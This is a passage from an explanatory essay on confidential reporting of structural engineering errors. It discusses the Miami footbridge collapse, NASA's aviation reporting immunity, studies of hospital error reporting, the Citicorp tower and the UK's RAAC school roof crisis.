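A worker may have some protection under the general whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. Hackitt recommended making the new regulator a "prescribed person" under that Act, an official body to which workers can report wrongdoing with legal protection from retaliation by their employers. The government planned to do this, according to Designing Buildings' *Mandatory occurrence reporting*. The Act sets stricter conditions for disclosures to outside bodies that are not prescribed. An engineer who wants legal protection from retaliation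 would therefore qualify more easily by reporting to the regulator than to CROSS.

### Cracks above an open road

On 10 March 2018, contractors placed a 174-foot concrete span for a footbridge over an eight-lane road beside Florida International University in Miami. Five days later it fell onto traffic, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) describes the investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

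The bridge was a truss, a frame of diagonal and vertical members joining the deck to a canopy. Most truss bridges have a frame along each side, but this one had a single frame down the middle, so the failure of one member could bring down the whole span. FIGG Bridge Engineers, the designer, had underestimated the load on the joint where two members met the deck at the north end and overestimated the joint's strength.

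The joint showed plenty of warning signs. On 24 February, while the span was still in the casting yard, workers heard a loud crack and found that the concrete at the joint had split. The cracks grew much larger after 10 March, when crews set the span on its piers and released the tension in steel rods inside one of the diagonals. Some became more than 16 millimetres wide, over 40 times the 0.4 millimetres that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. Between 13 February and 13 March, the inspection firm Bolton, Perez sent the builder three reports on cracks in the span.

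On the afternoon of 12 March the builder, MCM, emailed photographs of the cracks to FIGG and described some of them as rather large and of concern. FIGG's design manager replied the next morning, "We do not see this as a safety issue", and repeated the assurance that evening. FIGG also recommended tightening the rods again, reasoning that this would return the bridge to an earlier state, when the cracks were smaller. The NTSB rejected this reasoning because the joint had already shifted and new tension could not push it back.

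At 9 a.m. on 15 March, FIGG presented its view to the university, the state transport department, MCM and Bolton, Perez. The engineer of record, the licensed engineer responsible for the design, had just looked at the joint. According to the minutes kept by Bolton, Perez, he said "the cracks look more significant in person than on the photographs". FIGG's minutes omit the remark and record that nobody expressed concern about safety. Workers tightened the rods while traffic passed below, and the span collapsed immediately afterwards, at about 1.46 p.m.

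These cracks did not need a confidential report to come to light, because every organisation with a say in the project already knew about them. The people in the room could also have had the road closed. Florida's rules gave the engineer of record authority to order a closure. Bolton, Perez could have arranged one with the university and the transport department, and the department could have closed the road by itself. A closure would not have been unusual, since FIGG and MCM had already requested lane or road closures for the project. Good Morning America quotes another official report as finding that the engineer of record should have had the bridge propped and the street closed "immediately".

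CROSS-US did not open until July 2019. If it had existed, an engineer who disagreed with FIGG could have sent it a report on the evening of 13 March, but the bridge collapsed less than 45 hours later. Even if staff had managed to edit and review the report in time, they would have published a warning about cracked joints without naming the road to close. CIRAS, which does contact the company responsible, tells callers with urgent concerns to go to a supervisor or use another suitable channel instead.

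An engineer in such a case has a duty to make sure that someone with authority stops the work and gets people out from under the structure. The ethics code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers, which the NTSB cites, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". On 15 March that meant openly contradicting the designer, naming the bridge, and demanding that the road stay closed until props could carry the full weight of the span. If the others at the meeting had refused, the engineer would have had to go over their heads. Even ordinary whistleblowing might have failed, because the state transport department, the obvious place to complain, had sent people to the meeting, where they heard the same assurances as everyone else.

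The NTSB recommended that Florida's agreements with local bodies require those responsible to close a bridge under construction and the road beneath it, and to support the bridge's full weight, as soon as structural cracks appear. Such a rule would leave less to judgement, so a worried inspector would not have to persuade the designer first.

A confidential report could have been more useful in August 2016, before the span was cast. Louis Berger, the firm hired to check the design independently, had offered to do the job in ten weeks for $110,000. It cut this to seven weeks and $61,000 after cheaper firms bid, and then did not check the joints, although they were still part of the agreed work. An engineer who saw this should have challenged it within the firm, and could also have told CROSS that checkers were dropping the joints to save money. Other bridge owners could then have asked what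 their own checkers had left out. But so few people knew about the reduced check that CROSS would probably have had to omit the fee, the dates and the type of bridge to protect whoever reported it.

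## What makes people report errors

An engineer who reported the unchecked joints of the Miami footbridge to CROSS would have gained little and risked a lot, because colleagues might have guessed who made the report and the firm might have lost a client.

People who report their own mistakes have more to lose. The client may sue for the cost of the repair, and the insurer may raise the firm's premium. Professional indemnity policies, which cover engineers against such claims, commonly forbid them to admit liability without the insurer's consent, so even a willing reporter may hesitate to write the mistake down. A useful report also takes time that no client pays for. In return, the reporter may get a dangerous structure repaired, spare someone else the same mistake, and feel relieved to have told somebody. Some schemes also protect reporters from penalties.

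### Weighing the gains against the losses

A simple inequality puts these together. A person reports when

*B* + *P* > *C* + *p* × *L*

*B* is the benefit the person expects, such as a repair, a lesson for others or relief. *P* is the value of any protection that comes with reporting, such as a waived fine. *C* is the time reporting takes, *p* is the chance that the report exposes the reporter, and *L* is what the reporter loses if it does.

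Suppose an engineer designed a floor that was too weak, and her firm has just repaired it. Writing a report would take her an hour, and she values the lesson for others as much as two hours of her time. If clients and colleagues learned that the mistake was hers, the harm to her would be equivalent to losing 100 hours. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| What the scheme offers | *B* + *P* | *C* + *p* × *L* | Does she report? |
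|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; 10% chance of exposure | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 | No |
| Confidentiality; 0.5% chance of exposure | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Yes |
| Confidentiality, but she could lose 300 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | No |
| The same, with feedback | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | Yes |
| The same, with immunity but no feedback | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | Yes |

Confidentiality lowers *p*. With 100 to lose and no immunity, the engineer reports only if she thinks the chance of exposure is below 1 in 100. Her decision depends on her own estimate, so a new scheme with excellent security but no track record may still receive few reports. Feedback raises *B*, because she can see that somebody used her report. It may also lower her estimate of *p*, since each published report that identifies nobody is a reason to trust the scheme's promise of confidentiality.

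Immunity adds *P*, but it has value only if the regulator might have found out anyway. In the last row, the chance of that is 5% and the penalty is 20, so immunity is worth 1. If the chance were 1%, immunity would be worth 0.2 and she would keep quiet. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace in view of radar therefore has much more reason to want immunity than an engineer whose mistake is hidden behind plaster.

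### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In 1966 Bobbie Allen, an American air safety official, told a seminar in Madrid that fear of lawsuits, regulators and punishment stopped people from passing on what they knew about incidents. Eight years later, on 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board.

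Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots, according to NASA's *ASRS*. There was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first tried to collect such reports itself. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), anyone involved in a violation could post a report to the agency's headquarters within five days. The FAA would then waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, unless the case included an accident, a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Senders could use the form to request anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

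Many pilots distrusted the FAA's own reporting scheme because it asked them to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while directing the scheme's replacement. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research and cannot punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. NASA also wanted them for its studies of human error. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA provided most of the funding. In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins, according to Billings, one of its founders. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the bulletins and were acting on 70.

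NASA also had an advantage over the airlines, several of which now run their own programmes. NASA argues that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad, and that others can't learn from its reports unless it shares them. United's 1974 warning, for example, did not go beyond the company.

Each ASRS form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which analysts can use to telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, posts it back as a receipt and keeps no copy, so the confidential report becomes anonymous. But NASA must pass reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the names still on them, and the FAA receives both.

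The immunity has two parts. The first is a rule, in force since 1979, that the FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, as the basis for enforcement, again except for crimes and accidents. Lawyers call this use immunity. The second part, transactional immunity, shields pilots from penalties even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not fine a person or suspend their certificate if:

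1. the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
2. it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
3. the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
4. the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A person can use the returned strip to prove that they met the fourth condition. The FAA can still record that the person broke the rules, and the waiver does not bind employers or people who sue. It also excludes air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme. A person may file any number of reports, but cannot get the waiver for five years after a finding of violation.

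These terms are narrower than the original ones, which covered everyone involved in an incident if any of them reported it. The FAA tightened them in July 1979 after a dispute over whether pilots needed transactional immunity. Reynard thought that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also thought a scheme could conceivably start without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity. The inequality helps explain why. Without use immunity, the report itself may become the evidence used to convict its author, so reporting increases the expected loss. A reporter with use immunity alone is no worse off than someone who stays silent.

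By April 2026 the ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It received about 400 a month at first, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and 11,992 in June 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 5,792 of those and mechanics sent 289, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Mechanics' errors are the most like those of structural engineers, because a badly fitted part may cause no trouble for months. Mechanics may have sent so few reports because they notice fewer of their errors, have less use for immunity, or are less likely to know about the scheme.

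The growth in reports does not prove that immunity works. Electronic forms have made reporting quicker, and airlines can now forward copies of their internal reports. NASA's record has probably helped too, by giving pilots reason to trust that their reports will stay confidential. FAA officials stated in 2021 that the ASRS had never had a breach of confidentiality in its 45 years under NASA.

CROSS offers confidentiality and feedback but neither kind of immunity. According to Soane, it had received 1,000 reports by December 2020, after fifteen years. In June 2026, NASA was receiving that many every two and a half days. The comparison is crude, because aircraft make many thousands of flights a day and each one gives several people a chance to break a written rule.

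Copying the FAA's waiver would probably help engineers less than it helped pilots. Most aviation incidents create no liability, as Reynard points out, and once the aircraft has landed safely there is usually nothing to pay for. A weak floor still has to be repaired, and somebody must pay for the props and new steel even if nobody was in danger. Clients, designers and insurers argue over who pays that bill, and a regulator cannot waive it.

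### What hospital staff do with their mistakes

Researchers have studied error reporting far more in hospitals than in engineering offices. The best-known study is by Amy Edmondson, who expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper. She studied eight randomly chosen units in two American teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They counted between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days in each unit. Edmondson also sent a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork to 289 staff, of whom 159 replied.

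The units with better-rated managers had more recorded errors. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of units matched exactly. The relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for how sick each unit's patients were. She thought staff in the units with better-rated managers were more willing to admit mistakes.

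Comparing the errors by how investigators found them supports this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because someone had volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. If good managers had caused more mistakes, the correlation should have been about as strong for the errors in the charts. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by openness. His ranking closely matched the error rates except in one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial".

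The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from those investigators detected. It therefore cannot show whether open units are safer. It suggests that managers should not take a low number of reports as proof of good work, and that the staff with the most to learn may be the least likely to speak up.

In surveys, hospital staff mention all the terms on the right-hand side of the inequality. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident* reviewed 110 articles and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of the consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, including 30 of litigation, 24 of blame and 10 of damage to a career. The reporting process was second, with 110 mentions. These counts measure how often researchers raised each barrier, not how many reports it prevents.

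Time seems to be a barrier to reporting almost everywhere. In an Australian survey covered by *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, more than half of the doctors thought the form took too long or the incident was too trivial to report. According to *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, staff at one English mental health trust named time as the biggest barrier, and many of them believed that reports existed mainly to assign blame. Staff who believe this face a high *L* as well as a high *C*.

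Feedback also appears to affect whether people report. A midwife interviewed for *Beyond the report* had filled in many forms, often with recommendations, and could not recall ever getting a response. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* compared 291 health workers in an Ethiopian hospital by how readily they reported incidents. Those who perceived a lack of feedback had about 0.3 times the odds of being frequent reporters, and so did those who feared legal penalties. Both estimates are imprecise, and the figure for feedback could plausibly lie between 0.11 and 0.90. People who seldom report may also have had little chance to receive a reply.

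The barriers people perceive do not always predict whether they report errors. In a Ugandan hospital, 65% of 158 staff agreed that punishment was a common barrier, and 59% said that managers failed to keep reporters' names confidential. But *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting* found no significant link between the barriers staff perceived and whether they reported. If nearly everyone in a hospital fears punishment, fear cannot explain why some report and others do not, though it may still reduce the total number of reports.

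Staff may also file no reports because they have noticed no errors. *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments* reports that 46 of 94 staff surveyed had not reported anything in the previous six months. Of these, 34 said they had noticed no error, and only one had chosen not to report. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, Mansouri and colleagues found that 49% of 251 Iranian nurses had experienced an error but that 71% had not reported it. Both surveys may understate the problem, because people may not admit that they failed to report an error.

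Reporting schemes can do little about shame. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that people feel ashamed of their errors and that groups magnify the shame, because their members need to look good or win promotion. Even if confidentiality hides a mistake from colleagues, the reporter must still describe it to a stranger.

### Just culture and the person who draws the line

Just culture is the principle that an organisation should not punish honest mistakes but may punish recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. Punishing a designer for an arithmetic slip will not make designers more accurate, and it teaches colleagues to hide their own slips. But if an organisation excused everything, a contractor who knowingly left out steel would have nothing to fear. Supporters often use a substitution test, in which they consider whether another competent person in the same position might have done the same.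 If so, the organisation should look for the cause in the training, the software or the deadline.

The FAA's condition that a violation be "inadvertent and not deliberate" is one version of this line. Rotor & Wing International warned pilots and mechanics that such conditions limit when a report protects them. A Western Airlines captain who landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming in 1979 claimed the waiver, but a federal appeals court refused it in Ferguson v. NTSB (1982) because he had not properly used his instruments to confirm where he was. The court held that an inadvertent act is one that does not result from a purposeful choice. Knocking over a cup of coffee while turning suddenly is inadvertent, but setting the cup on the edge of a table is a choice, even if the person did not want it to spill.

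This distinction is awkward for engineers, as the private house with the weak floor shows. The designers entered a blockwork wall as concrete to save time, which was a purposeful choice under the court's definition. But they did not choose a floor with half the steel it needed, and they probably did not know that the software would turn the wall into a beam. They might well pass the substitution test, because another engineer with the same program and deadline could have taken the same shortcut.

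Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects that the line between honest error and recklessness does not exist until somebody draws it. He argues that what matters in practice is who has the power to draw it. An employer has an interest in blaming one careless designer when the real cause was a deadline set by management. A judge sees the case after the collapse, when the danger looks obvious. People have to decide whether to report before that judgement is made. If the designers of the floor thought they had an even chance of qualifying for immunity, the offer of immunity would be worth only half as much to them.

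CROSS largely avoids this problem because its staff can publish a lesson about the wall without deciding whether the designer was unlucky or careless. Soane's January 2020 slides list "just culture" as a feature of the planned mandatory system, whose regulator can prosecute, but not of voluntary reporting to CROSS.

### Whose mistakes reach CROSS

Soane has noted that many of the most useful reports come from organisations that have already solved the problem. By then the client usually knows about the mistake and someone has agreed to pay for the repair, so the reporter has less to lose. An engineer has the most reason to stay silent after finding an error in a finished building that nobody else has noticed. Exposure would be expensive, and immunity would offer little because nobody else is likely to find the mistake. CROSS probably hears least about errors of this kind, though they may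 be the ones that could still cause a collapse.

Published reports seldom present an error as the reporter's own. Of six CROSS reports that Livesey and the trade magazines describe, three question guidance or test evidence that many designers use, on crane foundations, tall timber buildings in a fire, and steel-framed walls that could burn from both sides. The other three concern faulty computer models, and none attributes the error to the reporter. Soane's 2020 list of subjects also includes general complaints, such as the consequences of low professional fees. Six reports chosen by editors are a poor sample, and CROSS's editing may also hide admissions by changing "we" to "the designers".

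Pilots seem more willing to admit fault. Reynard wrote that people admitted human error in more than 70% of the first 297,000 ASRS reports. In the August 2026 issue of *Callback*, the ASRS newsletter, two of the five reports are by private pilots who had entered controlled airspace by mistake. One says he turned east along the coast near Monterey because he did not like flying low over water, then realised he was half a mile inside the airspace. In a third report, a pilot lists his own crew's late use of traffic data among the causes of a near collision with a Boeing 747. If the FAA might otherwise have penalised them, all three had an incentive to report that CROSS cannot offer.

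Evidence about engineers' own reasons for reporting is thin and comes mostly from people who run the schemes. Livesey wrote in *Safety reports stress need for cultural change* (2023) that people must know about CROSS and trust it before they will report a concern. Newsletter subscriptions had risen by 40% since the 2021 relaunch, and CROSS had received just over 100 new reports. He expected awareness to grow before reporting did. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if engineers were happy to read about other people's mistakes and unwilling to report their own.

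### The Citicorp tower

In 1978 William LeMessurier, a prominent American structural engineer, concluded that a skyscraper he had designed, the 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan, could collapse in a storm. The tower had opened the year before. Because a church occupied one corner of the site, he had stood the tower on tall columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. The public knows about his discovery largely from LeMessurier himself, who told the story to Joe Morgenstern for an article in *The New Yorker* in May 1995.

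By that account, a student's question about the columns led LeMessurier to look again at diagonal winds, which strike two faces of a building at once. New York's code only required engineers to consider winds perpendicular to a face. He calculated that diagonal winds increased the force in some steel braces by 40%. He had specified welded joints in the braces, but his office had since accepted cheaper bolted ones without considering diagonal winds.

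The load on the bolts rose by much more than 40%, because the weight of the building pressed the joints together and the bolts resisted only the remaining pull. Suppose the wind pulls on a joint with a force of 100 and the weight presses back with 75. The bolts then hold 25. If the pull rises by 40% to 140, they must hold 65, an increase of 160%, which is the figure LeMessurier reached. After consulting wind specialists, he estimated that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower would come about once every 16 years, if a power cut disabled the machine that damped its swaying.

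LeMessurier expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace. He also could not report in confidence, because only the owner could order the repair. In the inequality, *p* was 1 and *L* was most of what he had, but *B* included the lives of people in and around the tower. He told the insurers, the architect and Citicorp's executives, and city officials soon knew too. From August to October, welders worked at night to cover more than 200 joints with steel plates. His insurer paid Citicorp $2 million. He lost much less than he had expected, and he told Morgenstern that the insurer even lowered his premium because it accepted that he had prevented a far larger claim.

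The public heard almost nothing. Citicorp described the welding as a precaution, and a strike closed the city's main newspapers for most of the repair period. Eugene Kremer, a professor of architecture, later criticised LeMessurier for his part in this, because people who lived and worked nearby could not decide for themselves whether to stay. Other engineers could not learn from the case until 1995.

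A scheme like CROSS could have published part of the lesson in 1978. Designers everywhere would have benefited from a warning to recalculate a structure for every wind direction before replacing welds with bolts. But the report would have had to omit the position of the columns, because anyone in New York could have recognised a tower with its columns at the middle of each side. Without that detail, readers would not have understood why diagonal winds mattered so much in this design.

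LeMessurier may also have overestimated the danger. In 2019 Park, Duthinh, Simiu and Yeo, researchers connected with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used modern methods to analyse a tall building with the same arrangement of columns and found that diagonal winds were not the more severe case. They did not establish how strong the original bolts were, and LeMessurier had to act on the calculations he had in 1978. But if they are right, the alarm was based partly on a mistake, and seventeen years of secrecy kept other engineers from checking it.

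## Whether the reports prevent failures

For CROSS to prevent a failure, somebody must report a hazard that the people responsible for similar structures do not already know about. After CROSS publishes the report, some of those people must act on it, for example by changing a design, inspecting a roof or installing a prop. At least one of the structures they act on must be one that would otherwise have failed.

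Each step needs its own evidence. A count of reports shows that people use the scheme. Comparing a report with what engineers already knew shows whether it revealed anything new. Surveys, instructions and revised codes can show that people acted on a report. To show that CROSS prevents failures, one would need to know how many structures would have failed without it.

### How many reports arrive

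CROSS had received 1,000 reports by December 2020, or about 67 a year. Its two founding institutions have more than 100,000 members between them, so that is at most about one report a year for every 1,500 members. This rate is rough because some engineers belong to both institutions, many members work abroad, and reporters need not belong to either.

Reporting seems to have slowed since then. According to Built Environment Journal, CROSS received about a hundred reports between its relaunch in March 2021 and February 2023, a third of them about fire. That makes about 55 reports a year, some 35 of them about structures. That is about half the earlier pace, despite a new website and many more subscribers, though the pandemic may explain part of the drop.

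For the scheme's twentieth anniversary in 2025, International Fire and Safety Journal put the total at more than 1,000 "reports and alerts", a number CROSS had reached five years earlier. Building Engineer's *CROSSUK* covers report number 1224, so if CROSS numbers its reports in order of arrival, the total has probably passed 1,200.

None of these figures shows how common a mistake is. The number of reports is the product of three things:

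*R* = *E* × *n* × *s*

The number of reports CROSS receives depends on how many errors exist, what share of them people notice, and what share of the noticed errors people report. CROSS knows only the number of reports. Sixty reports could come from 600 errors, if people notice half of them and report a fifth of those, or from 6,000 errors, if people notice a tenth and report a tenth of those.

Hospital surveys give some idea of how small *s* can be. In Mansouri and colleagues' survey of Iranian nurses, *s* was about three in ten, and the survey could not count errors that nobody noticed. Hospitals can look for the missing errors by reading patients' charts, as investigators did in Edmondson's study. A similar check on structures would require choosing finished buildings at random, repeating the calculations and opening up the walls.

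People also choose whether to report, so the mix of reports may differ from the mix of errors. Soane acknowledged this in January 2020 but expected the results to become more representative as data accumulated. More data will not correct this kind of bias. Suppose half of all errors occur in design and half in construction, and people report 1% of the design errors and 3% of the construction errors. Design errors will then make up a quarter of the reports, however many CROSS receives.

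The same problem affects a list of the "top causes of structural failure from CROSS" that Bell compiled and Soane showed in January 2021. The first cause listed is managers who do not make quality a priority. Engineers are probably more willing to report their managers' failings than their own arithmetic errors, though Bell may be right about the managers.

### RAAC before the Kent collapse

The best-documented test of what a warning can achieve involves reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC). Manufacturers made it without stones, used chemicals to fill it with gas bubbles, and cured it with heat. It was light and cheap to install, and builders used it widely for the flat roofs of schools and hospitals, mostly between the 1960s and 1980s.

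RAAC grips its steel bars much less firmly than ordinary concrete does, so a roof plank relies on crossbars to anchor the main bars. If the main bars stop short of the wall, or too little of the plank rests on it, the end of the plank can shear off. RAAC is also porous, and only a coating protects the steel from rust.

SCOSS's *Failure of Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) Planks* (2019) summarises the early history. Many planks from the mid-1960s failed in the 1980s, and owners demolished a large proportion of the roofs built with them. In 1996 the Building Research Establishment (BRE) reported that some planks were sagging and cracking and that their steel had begun to rust. SCOSS warned of the problem in 1999, and BRE published test results and further advice on inspection in 2002. References to RAAC planks disappeared from the relevant British and European standards between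 1997 and 1999, according to Built Environment Journal.

The early warnings were mild. Tes' *RAAC timeline* quotes a SCOSS report, apparently from 1999, in which the committee urged schools with pre-1980 RAAC planks to have their roofs inspected if they had not been checked since 1994. But the committee added that deterioration generally "does not jeopardise structural safety". A headteacher with a small budget could easily have concluded that the inspection could wait.

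The roof above the staff room of Singlewell Primary School in Gravesend, Kent, collapsed on a weekend in July 2018, when nobody was inside. Hill reports in *The ‘ticking time bomb’ leaving schools ‘liable to collapse’* that the first signs of strain had appeared only 24 hours earlier.

Later accounts disagree about the year of the collapse. Baroness Barran, then the schools minister, told MPs it was 2017 in the Education Committee's *Unsafe concrete in education settings* (2023). Patrick Hayes, technical director of IStructE, gave 2019 in the Education Committee's *Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) and management of school estates* (2025), as does *Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) Decking Safety Alert* from NFRC, a roofing trade body. It can't have been 2019, because the Department for Education and the Local Government Association warned owners of school buildings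 about the collapse in December 2018. SCOSS, writing ten months after the collapse, also dated it to 2018, so July 2018 is almost certainly right.

### What confidential reports added

SCOSS warned in its May 2019 alert that RAAC planks had an estimated useful life of about 30 years and that those made before 1980 were past it. It advised that "consideration is given to their replacement", which is weaker than Hill's claim that it recommended replacing them all. Since there was no central register of RAAC roofs, SCOSS told owners to search their records, ask maintenance staff about leaks, and look for sagging planks or pools of rainwater.

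The most useful part of the alert described how the Kent roof had failed. Shear cracks had formed beside a support, and the steel may have stopped short of that support. SCOSS stressed that the collapse had been sudden and told engineers not to assume that they would have adequate warning before other roofs failed.

The alert therefore rested on a collapse that the government had already announced. The CROSS panel also attributed the alert to that collapse in its commentary on report 1224. The only other recent case in the alert was damaged but intact planks at a shop, which somebody had reported to SCOSS in early 2019, possibly through CROSS. Soane later named RAAC among the subjects on which "we issued early warnings". SCOSS did warn about RAAC early, in 1999, but CROSS did not exist until 2005.

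A timeline in The Independent seems to be wrong that SCOSS was already investigating a collapsed school roof in 2017, which would mean the committee knew about the danger a year before Singlewell. The entry looks like a garbled version of report 908, which CROSS received only after the alert and published in May 2020 as *Failure of RAAC planks in schools*.

The reporter was a structural engineer who had investigated the collapse of a classroom roof in 2017. Nobody was in the room when it fell. Alterations by the school had left the roof planks with too little support at their ends, and the planks sheared when blocked gutters let rainwater build up during a storm. The engineer told CROSS about the collapse after reading the alert.

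CROSS had been open for twelve years when that classroom roof fell, but nobody sent it a confidential report about RAAC collapses until the danger was public. If the engineer had reported the failure promptly, SCOSS could have warned schools before the Singlewell roof failed, also suddenly and near a support. The engineer may have thought in 2017 that the alterations and blocked gutters made the case a one-off.

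Report 908 was one of several that followed the alert, so a rise in RAAC reports at that time would have reflected the alert's effect on CROSS's readers more than the condition of roofs. The reports were still useful. By then the engineer was frequently finding RAAC and had learned that many schools did not know they had it. CROSS considered this urgent enough to publish ahead of its newsletter.

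Another confidential report exposed a gap in the alert. SCOSS had advised that buildings built outside the 1960s to 1980s were unlikely to be affected, and had described RAAC as a material for flat roofs. CROSS's *RAAC planks found on pitched roof of 1990s hospital building* (2022) concerned a building that an owner following this advice would have skipped. The Department for Education's *Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete Identification Guidance* gives a wider range, from the 1950s to the mid-1990s, and includes some pitched roofs.

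The clearest effect on the profession was a new study group on RAAC. IStructE says the alert and the reports to CROSS led it to set up the group, which was open to non-members and went on to publish guidance on assessing the panels. In August 2023, when ministers were deciding whether to close classrooms, officials spent much of the month going through the options with IStructE. CROSS had helped to create the group of engineers who could advise the officials, although it had not discovered the problem.

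### Four years from alert to closures

The National Audit Office's *Condition of school buildings* (2023) describes a slow search for RAAC. The Department for Education had considered RAAC a potential problem since late 2018, and by early 2021 it had helped to issue warning notes and a guide to identifying the material. But it did not ask all the bodies responsible for schools whether their buildings contained RAAC until March 2022, almost three years after the alert. That September, the Office of Government Property, which advises departments on their buildings, warned that RAAC was "now life expired and liable to collapse".

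By May 2023, 6,300 of the 14,900 schools with buildings of the relevant age (42%) had told the department they had finished checking. Specialists had visited 196 schools and confirmed RAAC in 65, of which 24 needed immediate action. Some owners had moved faster, such as Norfolk's council, which investigated 58 of its schools, according to Hill. But nobody counted how many roofs owners had propped or replaced because of the alert.

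Three more failures changed the government's policy in the summer of 2023. At a school elsewhere in the UK, a plank failed but wedged in place, so the department's experts could spend two days examining it. They concluded they would not have graded it as critical before it failed. The department then learned of a similar failure in a commercial building. In late August, large pieces of concrete fell at an English school while workmen were drilling, and that roof would not have been graded as critical either.

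Until then, schools had to vacate only the areas under RAAC that was graded as critical. Days before the autumn term, the department asked schools to close every area with RAAC. It had confirmed 174 cases by 14 September, and the final number was 234 or 237. A secondary school in Stepney, east London, sent 1,800 pupils home.

Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the planks had failed at their ends, where damage is very hard to see from below. Surveyors would have had to drill into many planks to be sure that a roof was safe. SCOSS had pointed to the same weakness in May 2019, but it left the decision about each roof to the owner and the owner's engineer.

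### Warning without the power to compel

SCOSS could not order owners to inspect their roofs, so an owner could ignore the alert and face no consequence unless the roof fell. In England the duty to keep a school safe falls on its "responsible body", usually a council, an academy trust or a church body.

The delay had causes other than the lack of legal power. False ceilings hid many of the planks, and small academy trusts often had no surveyor who would recognise them. There was also too little money, as the department asked in 2020 for an average of £4 billion a year for school buildings and the Treasury allocated £3.1 billion. The department's questionnaire also contributed. Barran admitted that the department had designed it to show whether responsible bodies could cope with RAAC, and so had not asked clearly enough whether they had any.

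The department also acted without a legal order in August 2023, when, by Barran's account, it "asked" schools to close the affected areas. But the request came from a minister, applied to every school with confirmed RAAC, and didn't require owners to make their own judgement. The department also assigned each school a caseworker, paid for surveys, and had already promised money to deal with immediate risks. By mid-September, it had questionnaire responses for 98.6% of the 15,158 school buildings from the RAAC period, though some owners said only that they did not know.

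CROSS and SCOSS had none of these advantages. They could describe the danger accurately, but they needed someone with money and authority to turn the warning into an instruction. The Welsh health service did this within seven months of the alert on glass balustrades. For schools, the instruction came only after more than four years and further failures.

Even with the government's full attention, replacing the roofs has been slow. *Progress being made with RAAC removal* (The Construction Index, 2025) reports official figures showing that in September 2025, 52 schools were free of RAAC and another 71 were "in the process of being rebuilt". But *In delivery?* (Dyson, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 100 schools with high-risk RAAC were still waiting for rebuilding to start, so the 71 probably included many where no work had begun. Ministers have promised to remove RAAC from all schools before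 the end of this Parliament, in 2029 at the latest. LBC's *Raac hospital rebuilds to miss 2030 deadline, watchdog warns* reports that replacements for the seven hospitals built mostly of RAAC will not open until 2032 or 2033.

Owners can make a roof safe long before they replace it. Chris Goodier, a professor at Loughborough University who studies RAAC, told MPs in 2025 that some hospitals still treat patients under roofs of about 10,000 panels that engineers have made safe. The years between the alert and the closures, when many schools did not know they had RAAC in their roofs, are therefore a better measure of how long people were in danger than the years since 2023.

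The government has since moved a little closer to compulsion. The Education Committee's *England's fragile school estate needs permanent solutions despite progress on RAAC* (February 2026) recommended that responsible bodies survey higher-risk types of building every three to five years. The government said it would ask these bodies, from autumn 2026, to confirm that they meet its standards for managing buildings, according to the committee's *Government responds to MPs' report on RAAC and school estate*. Those that do not will get a plan to improve within 12 months.

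### The risk pyramid

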